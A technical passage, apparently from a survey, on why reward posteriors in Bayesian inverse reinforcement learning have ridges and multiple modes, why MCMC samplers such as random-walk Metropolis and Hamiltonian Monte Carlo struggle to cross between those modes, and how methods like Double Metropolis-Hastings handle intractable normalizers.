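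The three priors differ in whether their log density is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards. A concave function is still concave along any straight line or plane, so a Gaussian prior, whose log density is concave, gives a single peak on every flat ridge that shaping produces. The log density of a Cauchy prior is not concave, so a ridge can have more than one peak.

Ramachandran and Amir's Beta prior for tasks with a few goal states is further from concave. Its density is proportional to

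1 / √[(R/R_max)(1 − R/R_max)],

which is lowest in the middle of the range and rises without limit towards both ends. If rewards lie between 0 and 20 and again add up to 10, the posterior density rises without limit towards (0, 10) and (10, 0) and is lowest at (5, 5). These peaks express what the analyst believed, namely that the goal is in one cell or the other. But the number of peaks grows quickly. With 16 states, the prior alone has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 of them, one for each way of setting every reward to its minimum or maximum.

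Ramachandran and Amir also tried an *Ising prior* in a dungeon game where neighbouring states are likely to have similar rewards. For two neighbouring states with rewards between −1 and 1 and a prior density proportional to exp(2R₁R₂), the density is highest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Every path between these points crosses a point where R₁ or R₂ is zero, so the prior has a barrier of 2 nats between the two modes before any data arrive.

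### Choices that nobody observed

In the *fork task*, the posterior has separate modes even with a Gaussian prior. The demonstrator first chooses between "stop", which gives a reward of 0 and ends the task, and "go", which leads to a fork. At the fork, left gives a reward of w and right gives −w. If the left road climbs and the right road descends, w might be how much the demonstrator likes hills. There is no discounting, α is 1, and the prior on w is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. We observe the demonstrator choose "go" 20 times but never see which road they take at the fork.

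A demonstrator who likes hills will go left and collect w, and one who dislikes them will go right and collect −w. In both cases going is worth |w|, so

P(go | w) = exp(|w|) / [exp(|w|) + 1] = 1 / [1 + exp(−|w|)].

Up to a constant, the log posterior is

−20 log(1 + exp(−|w|)) − w²/18.

If w is 0, both choices have the same reward, so the demonstrator would choose "go" half the time. The 20 observations then have a probability of about one in a million. The posterior therefore has a valley at zero and two equal peaks, at w = 3.83 and w = −3.83. The barrier between the peaks is 12.6 nats, so the density at each peak is about 300,000 times the density at zero.

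More data of the same kind make the valley deeper:

| Observed choices of "go" | Peaks | Barrier (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.56 | 0.37 |
| 5 | ±2.74 | 2.7 |
| 20 | ±3.83 | 12.6 |
| 100 | ±5.16 | 67.3 |

Each further observation adds nearly log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the gap in log posterior between the peaks and zero, because the observation is almost certain at the peaks and has probability one half at zero. The two peaks stay equally high. But if we saw the demonstrator turn left once at the fork, the negative peak would move to about −2.09, and the positive peak would be about 250 times as high as the negative one.

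Each independent fork task doubles the number of modes. If the demonstrator faces ten fork tasks, each with its own weight and 20 observed choices of "go", every weight can be positive or negative, so the posterior has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally high peaks.

The general reason is that Q\* is a maximum. Each policy's value is linear in the reward, and Q\* is the largest of these values, so it is a convex function of the reward, like the V shape of |w|. The log likelihood of an observed action is

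αQ\*(s,a) − log Σ_b exp(αQ\*(s,b)).

The first term is convex, so it can create a valley. The second is concave and counteracts this. In the fork task, the first term outweighs the second at w = 0.

The depth of the valley depends on the model of the demonstrator. A soft-optimal demonstrator replaces the maximum with the smooth function log(exp(w) + exp(−w)), which is 0.69 at w = 0. This makes "go" somewhat attractive even when neither road is better, and the barrier falls to 6.9 nats. For a perfectly optimal demonstrator who may break ties either way, every value of w is compatible with "go", so there is no valley. But if stopping gave a reward of 1, an optimal demonstrator would go only if w were at least 1 or at most −1, so the compatible rewards would form two sets with a gap between them.

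Robots have a similar problem when another driver has only just come into view. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) studies settings of this kind, where several objectives can explain the same short observation. Its experiments test whether the learned posterior captures more than one peak and whether visual cues reduce the uncertainty. ("Multi-modal" in the title refers to the different kinds of observation.)

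### Why shared weights matter

The fork task also depends on the restriction that one number sets the reward of both roads. The only path from w = 3.83 to w = −3.83 therefore goes through zero, where neither road gives a reward. If instead the left road has reward a and the right road has reward b, each with its own Gaussian prior with standard deviation 3, the peaks are at (3.83, 0) and (0, 3.83). A path between them can go through (3.27, 3.27), where both roads give a reward and the demonstrator still has a good reason to go. The barrier there is only 0.69 nats, so the density is about half that at the peaks.

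More generally, the likelihood by itself has no barriers if every state and action can have any reward, even when the demonstrator leaves some states unvisited. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) note that reward functions and Q\* functions then correspond one to one. The Bellman equation therefore turns the straight line between the action values of any two rewards into a continuous path between those rewards. The log likelihood is concave in the action values, so along this path it never drops below the lower of its two end values. The same argument works with state values if each state has its own reward and actions have none. In these cases, separate modes need a contribution from the prior, as in the fork with a and b. If a few weights determine all the rewards, the path may pass through rewards that the model cannot represent, and the likelihood itself can have barriers.

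In the 3 × 3 grid of the ValueWalk experiment, by contrast, two explanations of the demonstrator's behavior do not form separate modes. The demonstrator might have headed for the corner to collect a positive reward, or to escape negative rewards in other cells, in which case the corner's own reward could be mildly negative. Each cell had its own reward, with a Gaussian prior of standard deviation 10, so the likelihood has no barrier between the two explanations.

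In the corridor, an intermediate reward function gives 0 for entering the right-hand cell and −1 for every other move. It predicts exactly the same choices as the prize of 10 or the penalty of 10/9 per move. The terminal reward can therefore change sign without worsening the fit.

The samples in Bajgar and colleagues' 2024 paper are consistent with one skewed region. Two samplers that move through the space in different ways, PolicyWalk and ValueWalk, gave matching distributions for all nine rewards, and a standard comparison between chains showed no sign of disagreement. The paper describes skew, strong correlations and a sharp edge where the ratio of two rewards reaches a limit, but no second peak.

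Larger experiments by Bajgar and colleagues (2026) support the same conclusion. They used 100 random 8 × 8 grids with Gaussian rewards for each state. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 states, so many later choices were unobserved. The variational method fits a Gaussian to the action values and a Gaussian approximation to the rewards, so it can represent only one peak. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90.1% of states, against 88.8% for ValueWalk, and the two methods gave the true rewards almost the same log density (−2.437 and −2.432). If the peaks had been widely separated, the Gaussian would probably have fitted worse than this. However, the interval score measures each state separately, and ValueWalk might have missed the same peaks. The result is also weak evidence about models in which a few weights determine the whole reward.

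### Unknown rationality

So far the observer has known how the demonstrator turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and the *planner* p is any function that turns a reward into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases. The pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

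Without restrictions on the planner, every reward is compatible with every policy, because p could be a rule that produces π whatever the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three such pairs:

- The planner ignores the reward and always produces π, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The planner greedily maximizes the immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for each action that π takes and 0 for all others.
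- The planner minimizes the immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for each action that π takes and 0 for all others.

They also show that if (p, R) is compatible, so is (−p, −R), where the planner −p plans for the negative of whatever reward it is given. In the corridor, the robot might want the prize and plan well, or hate the prize and plan as badly as possible. Watching the robot in more environments may not reveal which is true, because the reversed planner with the reversed reward can make the same choices in every environment.

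A preference for simple explanations does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. A short extra program can derive π from any compatible pair, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than π. The three pairs above are only slightly longer than π, and reversing both signs also adds very little. The pair that people would consider reasonable is probably longer, because it must specify how strong every bias is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim qualitatively and state it as a conjecture. The other results assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short.

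Suppose a Boltzmann demonstrator chooses between an option with reward r and an option with reward zero. It takes the first with probability 1/(1 + exp(−αr)). If α must be positive, the values of α and r that fit the demonstrator's choices lie on the one-branched curve described earlier. If α may be negative, so that the demonstrator tends to pick the worse option, the posterior has a second branch.

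If r and α have Gaussian priors centred on zero, with standard deviations of 3 and 1, and the demonstrator takes the first option 20 times out of 20, the posterior has peaks at α = 1.17, r = 3.50 and at α = −1.17, r = −3.50. Every path between them passes through a point where α or r is zero and the demonstrator would choose at random, which creates a barrier of 12.2 nats in log posterior density. An analyst could give negative values of α a low prior probability, such as 1%. But if the prior is otherwise symmetric, the posterior probability that α is negative will still be 1% after a million choices.

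Suppose the log odds of taking the first option are h + r, where h is the strength of a habit and r is the strength of the preference for that option. The data determine only the sum, so a straight ridge runs from pure habit to pure preference. This ridge connects the explanation in which the demonstrator wants nothing to the ordinary one, but the reversed explanation remains separate.

Analysts remove the reversed branch by assumption. In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) treat α as unknown but give it a Gamma prior, which allows only positive values. They also use a Dirichlet prior, which makes the rewards non-negative and sum to 1, so neither their sign nor their scale can change. Armstrong and Mindermann would call the restriction on α a *normative assumption*, because no observation of behaviour could establish it.

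Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf found the Boltzmann form hard to justify and proposed an alternative. They first infer the policy, then assume that it loses at most ε compared with the best possible policy, and place a prior on ε. In the fork task, the policy "go, then left" loses |w| − w, so it is within ε of optimal if w is greater than −ε/2. The policy "go, then right" is within ε of optimal if w is less than ε/2. When both policies are equally likely, ε is small, and w is otherwise uniform over a wide range, values of w near zero have twice the density of values further out because they fit both policies. The posterior therefore peaks around w = 0, where the Boltzmann posterior has a valley.

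### Several experts and their labels

A data set may also contain behaviour from several people who want different things. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the case where each trajectory follows the optimal policy for one of several reward functions, and the observer knows neither how many reward functions there are nor which one each trajectory is optimal for. The paper calls the groups of trajectories that share a reward function "behavioral modes", which are different from modes of the posterior. A posterior over all the reward functions together could have a single peak, except that swapping their labels produces others.

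Suppose two experts each choose 20 times between an option with reward r and an option with reward 0. One expert always takes the first option and the other never does. A model with two rewards, r₁ and r₂, fits well with r₁ = 3.83 and r₂ = −3.83. It fits equally well with the values swapped, because the data don't determine which expert has r₁. On any path between these two solutions, r₁ and r₂ must be equal at some point, where a single reward has to fit both experts' choices. The barrier is about 24 nats with α = 1, the same Gaussian prior as in the fork task, and equal chances of each expert having either reward.

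Statisticians call this *label switching*. As *Folded Transport MCMC* (2026) explains, a mixture model with m interchangeable components has m! equivalent modes. Three experts give 6 modes, and ten give 3,628,800. Averages over all the modes are useless for describing individual experts, and *Clustering Multivariate Data using Factor Analytic Bayesian Mixtures* (2019) notes the same problem for mixtures in general. In the example, r₁ and r₂ both have a posterior mean of 0, which describes neither expert.

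Missing some of the copies often does no harm, since they all describe the same set of rewards. But it does matter when estimating the model's overall evidence, P(D), according to *Computational Solutions for Bayesian Inference in Mixture Models* (2018). With three experts, an estimate based on one copy would be too small by a factor of 6.

The number of experts is usually unknown too. Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, handle this with a *Dirichlet process*, a prior over ways of grouping the trajectories. A trajectory joins an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new one with probability proportional to a number called the concentration. Their sampler first proposes a new group for each trajectory and accepts or rejects it according to how well the group's reward explains that trajectory.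 It then updates each group's reward, using the slope of the log posterior to choose the direction, and repeats both steps.

Such a model can also have peaks that group the wrong trajectories together, and unlike relabelled copies, these change the answer. Choi and Kim compared their sampler with an older method that alternates between assigning trajectories and refitting the rewards, and can only move uphill. On a simulated highway with three kinds of driver, the older method found 2.2 groups on average when allowed three, and its policies lost 4.53 in value compared with the true optimal ones. Choi and Kim's sampler found 3.1 groups on average, and its policies lost 0.36. In a separate grid experiment, they attributed the older method's erratic results to getting stuck at local solutions.

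Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, tested a similar sampler on a 10 × 10 grid containing coloured objects. One type of expert liked red and avoided blue, and the other did the opposite. Each type supplied ten trajectories of 20 steps. After 500 sweeps through the data, the sampler had sorted all 20 trajectories correctly.

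Shorter runs of 300 sweeps, at concentrations of 1, 3 and 5, all ended with three groups and the same poor score of 0.458, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Katupilla and Lakshminath suggest that the chain had reached an intermediate mode and needed more sweeps to leave it. That is plausible but uncertain, because all the short runs used the same random seed. The main run had the same settings as one of the short runs but reached two groups by about sweep 250, so the two runs must have differed in some other way.

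The recovered rewards were also inaccurate, even though the groups were correct. After normalizing the weight vectors to length 1, the average distance between the true weights and the nearest recovered ones was 1.355. Unit vectors at right angles are 1.41 apart, so the recovered weights pointed in directions almost unrelated to the true ones. Katupilla and Lakshminath nevertheless describe the weights on red and blue as accurately recovered.

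The sampler did worse with a third type of expert, who liked black and avoided green. The default grid had no blue objects, so liking blue and avoiding red was equivalent to avoiding red, and the score was 0.58. On a grid with all three colours, the score was 0.48. The paper reports that the sampler found the right number of groups in every run, which conflicts with its report that on the second grid the sampler found three groups only between sweeps 150 and 250 and then repeatedly merged two of them. The merged experts behaved much alike, so the posterior may have favoured two groups, in which case the sampler was not stuck.

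### Interchangeable weights in neural networks

A neural reward model can have many modes that all represent the same reward. Take a network with one hidden layer,

R(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ tanh(uⱼ·x),

where x describes the state, and each hidden unit j has input weights uⱼ and an output weight vⱼ. Swapping two units changes the order of the sum but not the total. Reversing the signs of both uⱼ and vⱼ also changes nothing, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). With eight hidden units, these changes give 8! × 2⁸, or about 10 million, settings of the weights for a typical reward. A Gaussian prior with the same spread for every unit gives them all the same density.

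In the ValueWalk experiments, Bajgar and colleagues inferred the reward in a task of balancing a pole on a cart by sampling the weights of a network for Q\* with eight hidden units. Reordering the units alone gives 40,320 settings of the weights that produce the same Q\*, and therefore the same reward. A sampler loses nothing by missing the other orderings, provided that it explores the different rewards.

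Similar sign changes occur in factor analysis, where a model explains many measurements by a few hidden factors. Reversing the signs of both a factor and its weights leaves the predictions unchanged. In *Overfitting Bayesian Mixtures of Factor Analyzers with an Unknown Number of Components* (2017), an algorithm that put the component labels in a consistent order did not stop the signs from switching back and forth.

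Some symmetries of a network produce ridges instead. If the hidden units use max(0, z) in place of tanh, we can multiply uⱼ by any positive number and divide vⱼ by the same number without changing the reward. A spare unit, one whose output weight is zero, can also connect the reordered copies. Its input weights can change freely until they match those of another unit, whose output weight can then shift gradually to the spare unit. The other unit is now the spare, and repeating the process can put the units in any order. The reward stays the same throughout, so the likelihood has no barrier between these copies, and only the prior can separate them.

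## Why Markov chain samplers stay in one mode

A Markov chain that moves in small steps can misrepresent a reward posterior that has a long, narrow ridge or separate modes. The chain needs many steps to travel along a ridge, even though it has no region of low density to cross. If the modes are separate, the chain may never enter the region of low density between them. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the slope of the log posterior, helps the chain move along a ridge faster but barely helps it cross between modes.

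### Walking along a ridge

Suppose a ridge is 10 units long and 0.1 wide. A random-walk sampler, which proposes a small step in a random direction, has to keep its steps to about 0.1, because most longer steps leave the ridge and the chain rejects them. Steps along the ridge are as likely to go back as forward, so after n steps the chain has typically moved 0.1 × √n. It needs about 10,000 steps to travel the whole length. In general, a ridge of length L and width d takes on the order of (L/d)² steps.

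Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the negative log posterior as the height of a landscape, so a ridge of the posterior becomes a trough. It places a ball at the current reward, gives it a random push, follows its path for a set time and proposes the endpoint. The program still has to calculate the path in steps of about 0.1, with one new slope calculation per step, but the ball keeps rolling in the same direction. It therefore covers the ridge in about 100 steps, and the number of slope calculations is on the order of L/d.

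This assumes that each path is long enough. If the paths on the same ridge are only 1 unit long, each push sends the ball in a new random direction, so the sampler needs about 10² = 100 paths of 10 pieces each, or 1,000 pieces. Mangoubi, Pillai and Smith (2018), in *Does Hamiltonian Monte Carlo mix faster than a random walk*, found this quadratic slowdown for short paths on a very narrow two-dimensional Gaussian.

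More data make the problem worse because they narrow the ridge without shortening it. In the two-state loop, a random walk needs about 2,400 steps after 100 observed choices and 240,000 after 10,000. A Hamiltonian sampler needs about 50 and 500 steps, respectively.

*Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) used 100,000 random-walk steps to infer 65 reward weights for an Atari game. The absolute values of the weights added up to 1, so they averaged about 0.015. The proposals had a standard deviation of 0.005, so the chain could change a weight by that average in roughly nine steps. Moving all the weight from one feature to another would take about (1/0.005)² = 40,000 steps, even without rejections, so the run had time for only two or three such moves. The paper plots the chain's path for three randomly chosen weights, which appear to mix rapidly. These plots are good evidence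 about small movements, but only weak evidence about whether the chain can shift all the weight between features.

Ridges can also bend. Guo, Ho and Singh (2025), in *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process*, studied an agent that infers Q\* from observed rewards rather than demonstrations. In one two-parameter example, the contours of the posterior look like two ellipses joined along a line, with a corner where the best action changes. Guo, Ho and Singh expect MCMC to struggle with such shapes. The corners come from the maximum in the Bellman equation, which also appears in the likelihood for demonstrations.

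### A sampler that failed with only one mode

Singh, Chopin and Whiteley showed in *Bayesian Learning of Noisy Markov Decision Processes* (2012) how far off an estimate can be when the sampler moves slowly. They inferred the value V(x) of each state from a controller's choices, after which the Bellman equation gives the rewards. In their model, the controller scores each action by the expected value of the next state plus Gaussian noise, and takes the action with the highest score.

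Adding the same number to every V(x) raises all the scores equally, so the choices don't change. Multiplying all the values and the noise by the same positive number doesn't change the choices either. Singh and his co-authors ruled out both changes before sampling by using a prior that forces the values to sum to zero and setting the variance of the noise to 1.

The standard sampler for this kind of model uses *data augmentation*, which treats the unseen scores as extra unknowns. It alternates between two steps:

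1. Draw new scores for every observed decision, given the current values, with the chosen action's score the highest.
2. Draw new values, given the scores.

The scores and the values are each easy to draw with the other held fixed, but they constrain each other closely, so neither can move far in a single draw. The sampler therefore moves through the joint space in small steps, like a random walk.

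Singh and colleagues added a move that takes little computation. It shifts all the scores by the same random amount, multiplies them all by the same positive factor, and then draws a new shift and factor together with the new values. The highest score in each decision stays the highest, so the scores remain consistent with every observed choice, but the sampler can now change hundreds of unknowns together.

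They tested both samplers on a problem with 7 states, 3 actions and 50 observed decisions. The sampler with the extra move ran for 1.5 million iterations, and the second half of its run gave the seventh state a posterior mean value of −8.41. The second half of the standard sampler's run gave a mean of −3.56, and its estimates for the other six states were also far off. The standard sampler did worse despite a better starting point, with every value at 10 instead of 100.

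The figure of −8.41 is itself a sampler's estimate, but versions with only the shift or only the scaling gave practically the same answer. The shift appeared to help more than the scaling. The probability of each choice is log-concave in the values, and Singh et al. used a flat prior in this test, so the posterior had no barriers and no second mode to miss. They cite a theorem that the extra move never makes the averages less precise if the scores are drawn exactly. Their program drew the scores with a Metropolis step, so the evidence for the improvement is experimental.

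### Waiting at a barrier

In the fork task, the observer sees 20 choices of "go" but never sees which road follows. The posterior has modes at w = ±3.83, separated by a barrier of 12.6 nats. A chain that moves in small steps has to pass through w = 0 to get between them. In the long run it visits each point in proportion to its density, which at w = 0 is about 1/300,000 of the density at the peaks. A barrier of B nats multiplies the waiting time for a crossing by about exp(B). This factor is 15 with 5 observed choices of "go", 300,000 with 20, and about 10²⁹ with 100.

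The actual waiting time also depends on the size of the steps. These figures, calculated from the fork task's posterior density, are for a Metropolis chain with Gaussian proposals:

| Standard deviation of proposals | Average steps between crossings |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 million |
| 0.5 | 490,000 |
| 1 | 14,000 |
| 4 | 20 |

The averages for small steps are slightly optimistic because they include crossings that the chain immediately reverses.

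Large steps work because the Metropolis rule depends only on the density at the two end points. A proposal from 3.83 to −3.83 has an acceptance probability of 1, since both points have the same density. Each mode has a standard deviation of about 1.6, so the usual advice for one dimension, to propose steps about two and a half times as wide as the target, gives steps of about 4. An ordinary, well-tuned random walk would therefore move between the modes of the fork task without difficulty.

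Large steps no longer work when the reward has more unknowns. Suppose it has nine other weights, and the data determine each to within about 0.2. If the proposal changes every weight by a random amount with standard deviation 4, each of the nine has a 4% chance of landing within 0.2 of its previous value. The chance that all nine do is 0.04⁹, or about 3 × 10⁻¹³. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 would work for these nine weights, but the chain would then cross between the fork task's modes only once in 19 million steps.

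Changing one weight at a time avoids this problem when the modes differ in only one weight. But in the example with two experts and two rewards, r₁ and r₂ have to swap values. Moving r₁ alone from 3.83 to −3.83 leaves neither reward able to explain the expert who always takes the first option, and lowers the log posterior by about 75 nats. The chain needs a proposal that changes both rewards together, and the programmer has to know this in advance.

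Mangoubi and colleagues make the same point with an equal mixture of two Gaussians, centred on −1 and 1 with standard deviation σ. Steps of about σ work well within each mode, but the time to cross between modes then grows like exp(1/(2σ²)), which is about 270,000 for σ = 0.2 and 5 × 10²¹ for σ = 0.1. Crossing takes only about 40 steps for σ = 0.2 and 80 for σ = 0.1 if the proposals have a standard deviation of 10. They see little practical use for this, because users normally don't know enough about the modes to choose such a step.

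*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* ran a chain of 200,000 steps, discarded the first 5,000 and kept every twentieth one after that, which left 9,750 draws. On the fork task with steps of 0.1, a chain of this length would have about a 1% chance of crossing between modes. The preference posterior is probably easier to sample. When the reward is linear in its features, the Bradley-Terry log likelihood is concave in the weights, so the preferences alone do not create barriers between modes.

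### Why momentum does not remove the barrier

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo simulates a ball rolling over a surface whose height is the negative log posterior density. In the fork task, the two modes are valleys in this surface, separated by a hill 12.6 nats high. A ball of mass 1 that starts at the bottom of a valley with momentum p can climb p²/2 nats, so it gets over the hill only if the magnitude of p is greater than about 5. The sampler draws p from a standard normal distribution, which produces a value this far from zero about once in two million draws. Changing the mass doesn't change this probability, because the sampler scales the momentum to match.

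The slope does not help either, because between the peak at 3.83 and the top of the hill it always pushes the ball back towards 3.83. The slope at a point depends only on the density nearby, so it contains no information about a mode further away.

Mangoubi and colleagues proved that this applies to their mixture of two Gaussians. When they tuned both samplers for a single mode, the convergence rates of the random walk and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo fell like exp(−1/(2σ²)) as σ shrank. The random walk result comes from their companion paper, *Simple Conditions for Metastability of Continuous Markov Chains* (2018), which gives conditions under which the mode hardest to leave determines the whole chain's convergence rate.

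For Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the proof rests on a limit on how easily the chain can leave any region S. If each path lasts for time T, then

P(leave S in one step) ≤ (T/2) × (density integrated over the boundary of S) / P(S).

In the fork task, let S be all positive values of w, so that its boundary is the single point w = 0. The density there, divided by the probability of S, is 9.2 × 10⁻⁷. With T = 1.6, about the width of one mode, the chance of crossing is at most 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ per path, so the sampler needs at least 1.4 million paths on average. (The theorem requires a smooth density, so strictly we should first round off the corner at w = 0.)

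Longer paths do not solve the problem, because doubling T at most doubles the chance of crossing in one path and also doubles the computation per path. The limit also covers a version of the method that adapts the pushes to the local shape of the posterior, and with its usual settings this version was no better on the mixture. The limit does not strictly cover the *no-U-turn sampler*, a popular version that chooses the length of each path automatically, although Mangoubi et al. expect similar limits there. Their analysis also assumes that the program follows each path exactly, whereas real programs approximate it.

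Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can still outperform a random walk when a posterior has both a long ridge and a second mode. Mangoubi and his co-authors describe a small, deep mode beside a long, banana-shaped one. A random walk may spend most of its time moving along the long mode, while a Hamiltonian sampler does that quickly and is limited only by the time it takes to cross between modes. A reward posterior can easily have this form, because reward shaping stretches each mode into a ridge. The Hamiltonian sampler would then sample one ridge accurately long before it found the other.

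Some recent runs are very short. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the no-U-turn sampler with 100 warm-up steps and 200 recorded ones, which it usually thinned to 50. If the limit above applies, these 300 steps would have at most about a 0.02% chance of crossing the fork task's barrier. The short runs may have done no harm in the environment where every state had its own reward, since the likelihood there has no barriers of its own. They could matter more where a few weights determine all the rewards. The method also started a new chain after each demonstration, so successive chains could settle in different modes, and the posterior would then appear to change for reasons unrelated to the demonstration.

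### The 2007 rapid-mixing theorem

Ramachandran and Amir proved that PolicyWalk converges quickly for a reward posterior with a uniform prior, which seems to conflict with these waiting times. Their proof uses a lemma by Applegate and Kannan from 1993. Let f be the log density on a cube with n dimensions, where every coordinate lies between −d and d. The lemma makes two assumptions:

- f changes by at most c times the largest change in any coordinate.
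- Along the straight line between any two points, f never drops more than b below the line that joins its end values.

The chain then comes within ε of its target in a number of steps on the order of n²d²c² exp(2b) log(1/ε).

The number b measures how far f is from being concave. A concave log density has b = 0 and no barriers. The lemma also allows for barriers, but its factor of exp(2b) grows exponentially with b. In the fork task, b is at least 12.6, so this factor is at least about 10¹¹.

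For N states, with every reward between −R_max and R_max, the proof runs as follows:

1. The prior is uniform, so drop it, together with the normalizing constant. This leaves f(R) = αΣᵢ Q\*(sᵢ,aᵢ).
2. Pick any fixed policy and replace Q\* with that policy's action values. The resulting function is linear in the rewards and never larger than f.
3. All action values lie between −R_max/(1 − γ) and R_max/(1 − γ). With N observations, the linear function is therefore at most b = 2αN·R_max/(1 − γ) below f.
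4. Because the linear function has no dips, f can dip by at most b.
5. Let R_max shrink in proportion to 1/N. Then b stays constant, c is of order N, and the lemma gives a number of steps of order N² log(1/ε).

With α = 1, N = 100, γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, b is 2,000 and exp(2b) is about 10¹⁷³⁷. With R_max = 1/100 and the other values unchanged, b is 20 and exp(2b) is about 2.4 × 10¹⁷. The second value does not grow with N, so it can serve as a constant in the proof, but no computer could run a chain for that many steps. A bound this large leaves open whether the chain is fast or slow.

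Steps 2 to 4 use very little about decision problems. Any function whose highest and lowest values differ by at most b satisfies the lemma's second condition, however many peaks it has, so the proof would also work for a posterior with a thousand modes if they were all shallow enough.

N also has two meanings, the number of states in the theorem and the number of observations in step 3. With 100 states, 1,000 observations and R_max = 1/100, b would be 200 rather than 20. The bound on c has an error that is easier to repair. The proof divides the largest possible change in f by a distance of order 1/N, although two rewards can be much closer together than that. The conclusion still holds, because changing every reward by at most x changes each action value by at most x/(1 − γ).

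### Why rescaling does not help

Multiplying the inferred rewards by a constant afterwards leaves the optimal policy the same, which is why Ramachandran and Amir wrote that small rewards are "not really a restriction". But the likelihood depends on α times the reward, so dividing every reward by 100 without changing α changes the posterior.

In the corridor, where the robot goes right from the middle cell, the gap between the two actions' values would fall from 1.9 to 0.019. The probability that a demonstrator with α = 1 goes right would fall from 87% to 50.5%, so we would learn almost nothing from the demonstrations. We could multiply α by 100 to restore the original probabilities, but b contains the product αR_max, so it would return to its old value too.

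The fork task shows the same trade-off. With a uniform prior on w between −10 and 10, 20 choices of "go" create a barrier of 13.9 nats. If w can only lie between −0.01 and 0.01, the barrier is 0.1 nats and a chain crosses it easily. But a demonstrator with such a weak preference chooses "go" at most 50.25% of the time, so the posterior is almost as flat as the prior. The theorem guarantees fast mixing for posteriors like this one, which the data have hardly changed.

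Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that the theorem does not cover infinite state spaces and that its bound, which grows with the square of the number of states, becomes useless for large finite ones. The exponential factor is a more serious problem. For 100 states, N² is 10,000, while exp(2b) is above 10¹⁷.

### The missing normalizer

Step 1 also drops the sum over actions in the Boltzmann likelihood, even though that sum depends on the reward. Ramachandran and Amir's rewards depend only on the state, and raising any state's reward can never lower a value of Q\*. Without the sum, the log posterior is highest when every state has the maximum reward, whatever the demonstrator did. All actions are equally good under that reward, so it doesn't explain any of the demonstrator's choices.

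When two rewards have to move in opposite directions, leaving out the sum exaggerates the barrier instead. In the fork task with w between −10 and 10, the log likelihood of 20 choices becomes 20|w|, and the barrier rises from 13.9 to 200 nats.

The theorem still holds after the correction. With two actions, the full log likelihood satisfies the lemma's second condition with the same b. With more actions, b at most doubles, because each observed action's log probability can differ from its value under zero reward by no more than 2αR_max/(1 − γ). In the example with R_max = 1/100, doubling b would raise the exponential factor from 2.4 × 10¹⁷ to 5.5 × 10³⁴.

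### Planning at every proposal

Each step may require planning, even when the chain rejects the proposal. Chan and van der Schaar point out that one round of planning can take hours in problems that require deep neural networks, and a sampler would need thousands of rounds. At one hour per step, the 490,000 steps that the fork task needs with proposals of 0.5 would take 56 years. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs the slope at every piece of every path, so a path of 100 pieces can require 100 rounds of planning.

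PolicyWalk reduces computation by starting its planning from the previous optimal policy, but this helps less with large steps. A jump to another mode may change the best action in many states, so the old policy is a worse starting point and planning takes longer. The method therefore saves the most computation on small steps, which cannot cross a barrier between modes. ValueWalk avoids the planning altogether.

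### When the normalizer is too hard to compute

Once Q\* is known, the sum over a handful of actions takes almost no time. But a robot may instead learn from complete trajectories, such as the path of an arm through space. The probability of a demonstrated trajectory ξ is then exp(αR(ξ)) divided by

Z(R) = ∫ exp(αR(ξ′)) dξ′,

where the integral covers every trajectory that the person could have shown. The Metropolis rule cancels P(D) but not Z(R), which is different for the old and the proposed reward. Statisticians call such a posterior *doubly intractable*.

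In *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, Hoegerman and Losey give an example in which a robot learns the angle s at which to hold a cup, from 0 (horizontal) to π/2 (vertical). One candidate reward, −5(s + 1), favours horizontal, and the other, −(π/2 − s), favours vertical. The two rewards have equal prior probability.

Suppose α = 1 and the person holds the cup horizontally. This scores −5 under the "horizontal" reward and −1.57 under the "vertical" one, so a robot that ignores the integral Z gives "horizontal" a probability of only 3%. But −5 is the best possible score under the "horizontal" reward, while −1.57 is the worst under the "vertical" one. Z is 0.0013 for "horizontal" and 0.79 for "vertical", and including it raises the probability of "horizontal" to 95%.

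*Double Metropolis-Hastings* makes this correction without computing Z:

1. Propose a new reward R′ near the current reward R.
2. Run a second, inner Metropolis chain over trajectories to generate an artificial demonstration ξ′ that a person with reward R′ might give.
3. Multiply the usual acceptance ratio by P(ξ′ | R)/P(ξ′ | R′).

With one real demonstration, the usual ratio contains Z(R)/Z(R′) and the extra factor contains Z(R′)/Z(R), so these terms cancel. In the cup example, a proposal to move from "horizontal" to "vertical" has a ratio of 31 if we ignore Z, so the chain would always accept it based on that ratio alone. A typical artificial demonstration for "vertical" has an angle of about 1.1, which makes the extra factor about 1/23,000. The chain then accepts the move with probability of about 0.1%.

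Hoegerman and Losey tested Double Metropolis-Hastings on three simulated robot tasks, each with 100 simulated people who gave three demonstrations. It had the lowest average error in every task, and ignoring Z had the highest. They also asked ten people to correct a real robot arm. When the model allowed each correction to depend on the earlier ones, Double Metropolis-Hastings again recovered the intended reward most accurately. On the cup example, it took 20% longer than estimating Z from random trajectories or replacing Z with its largest term.

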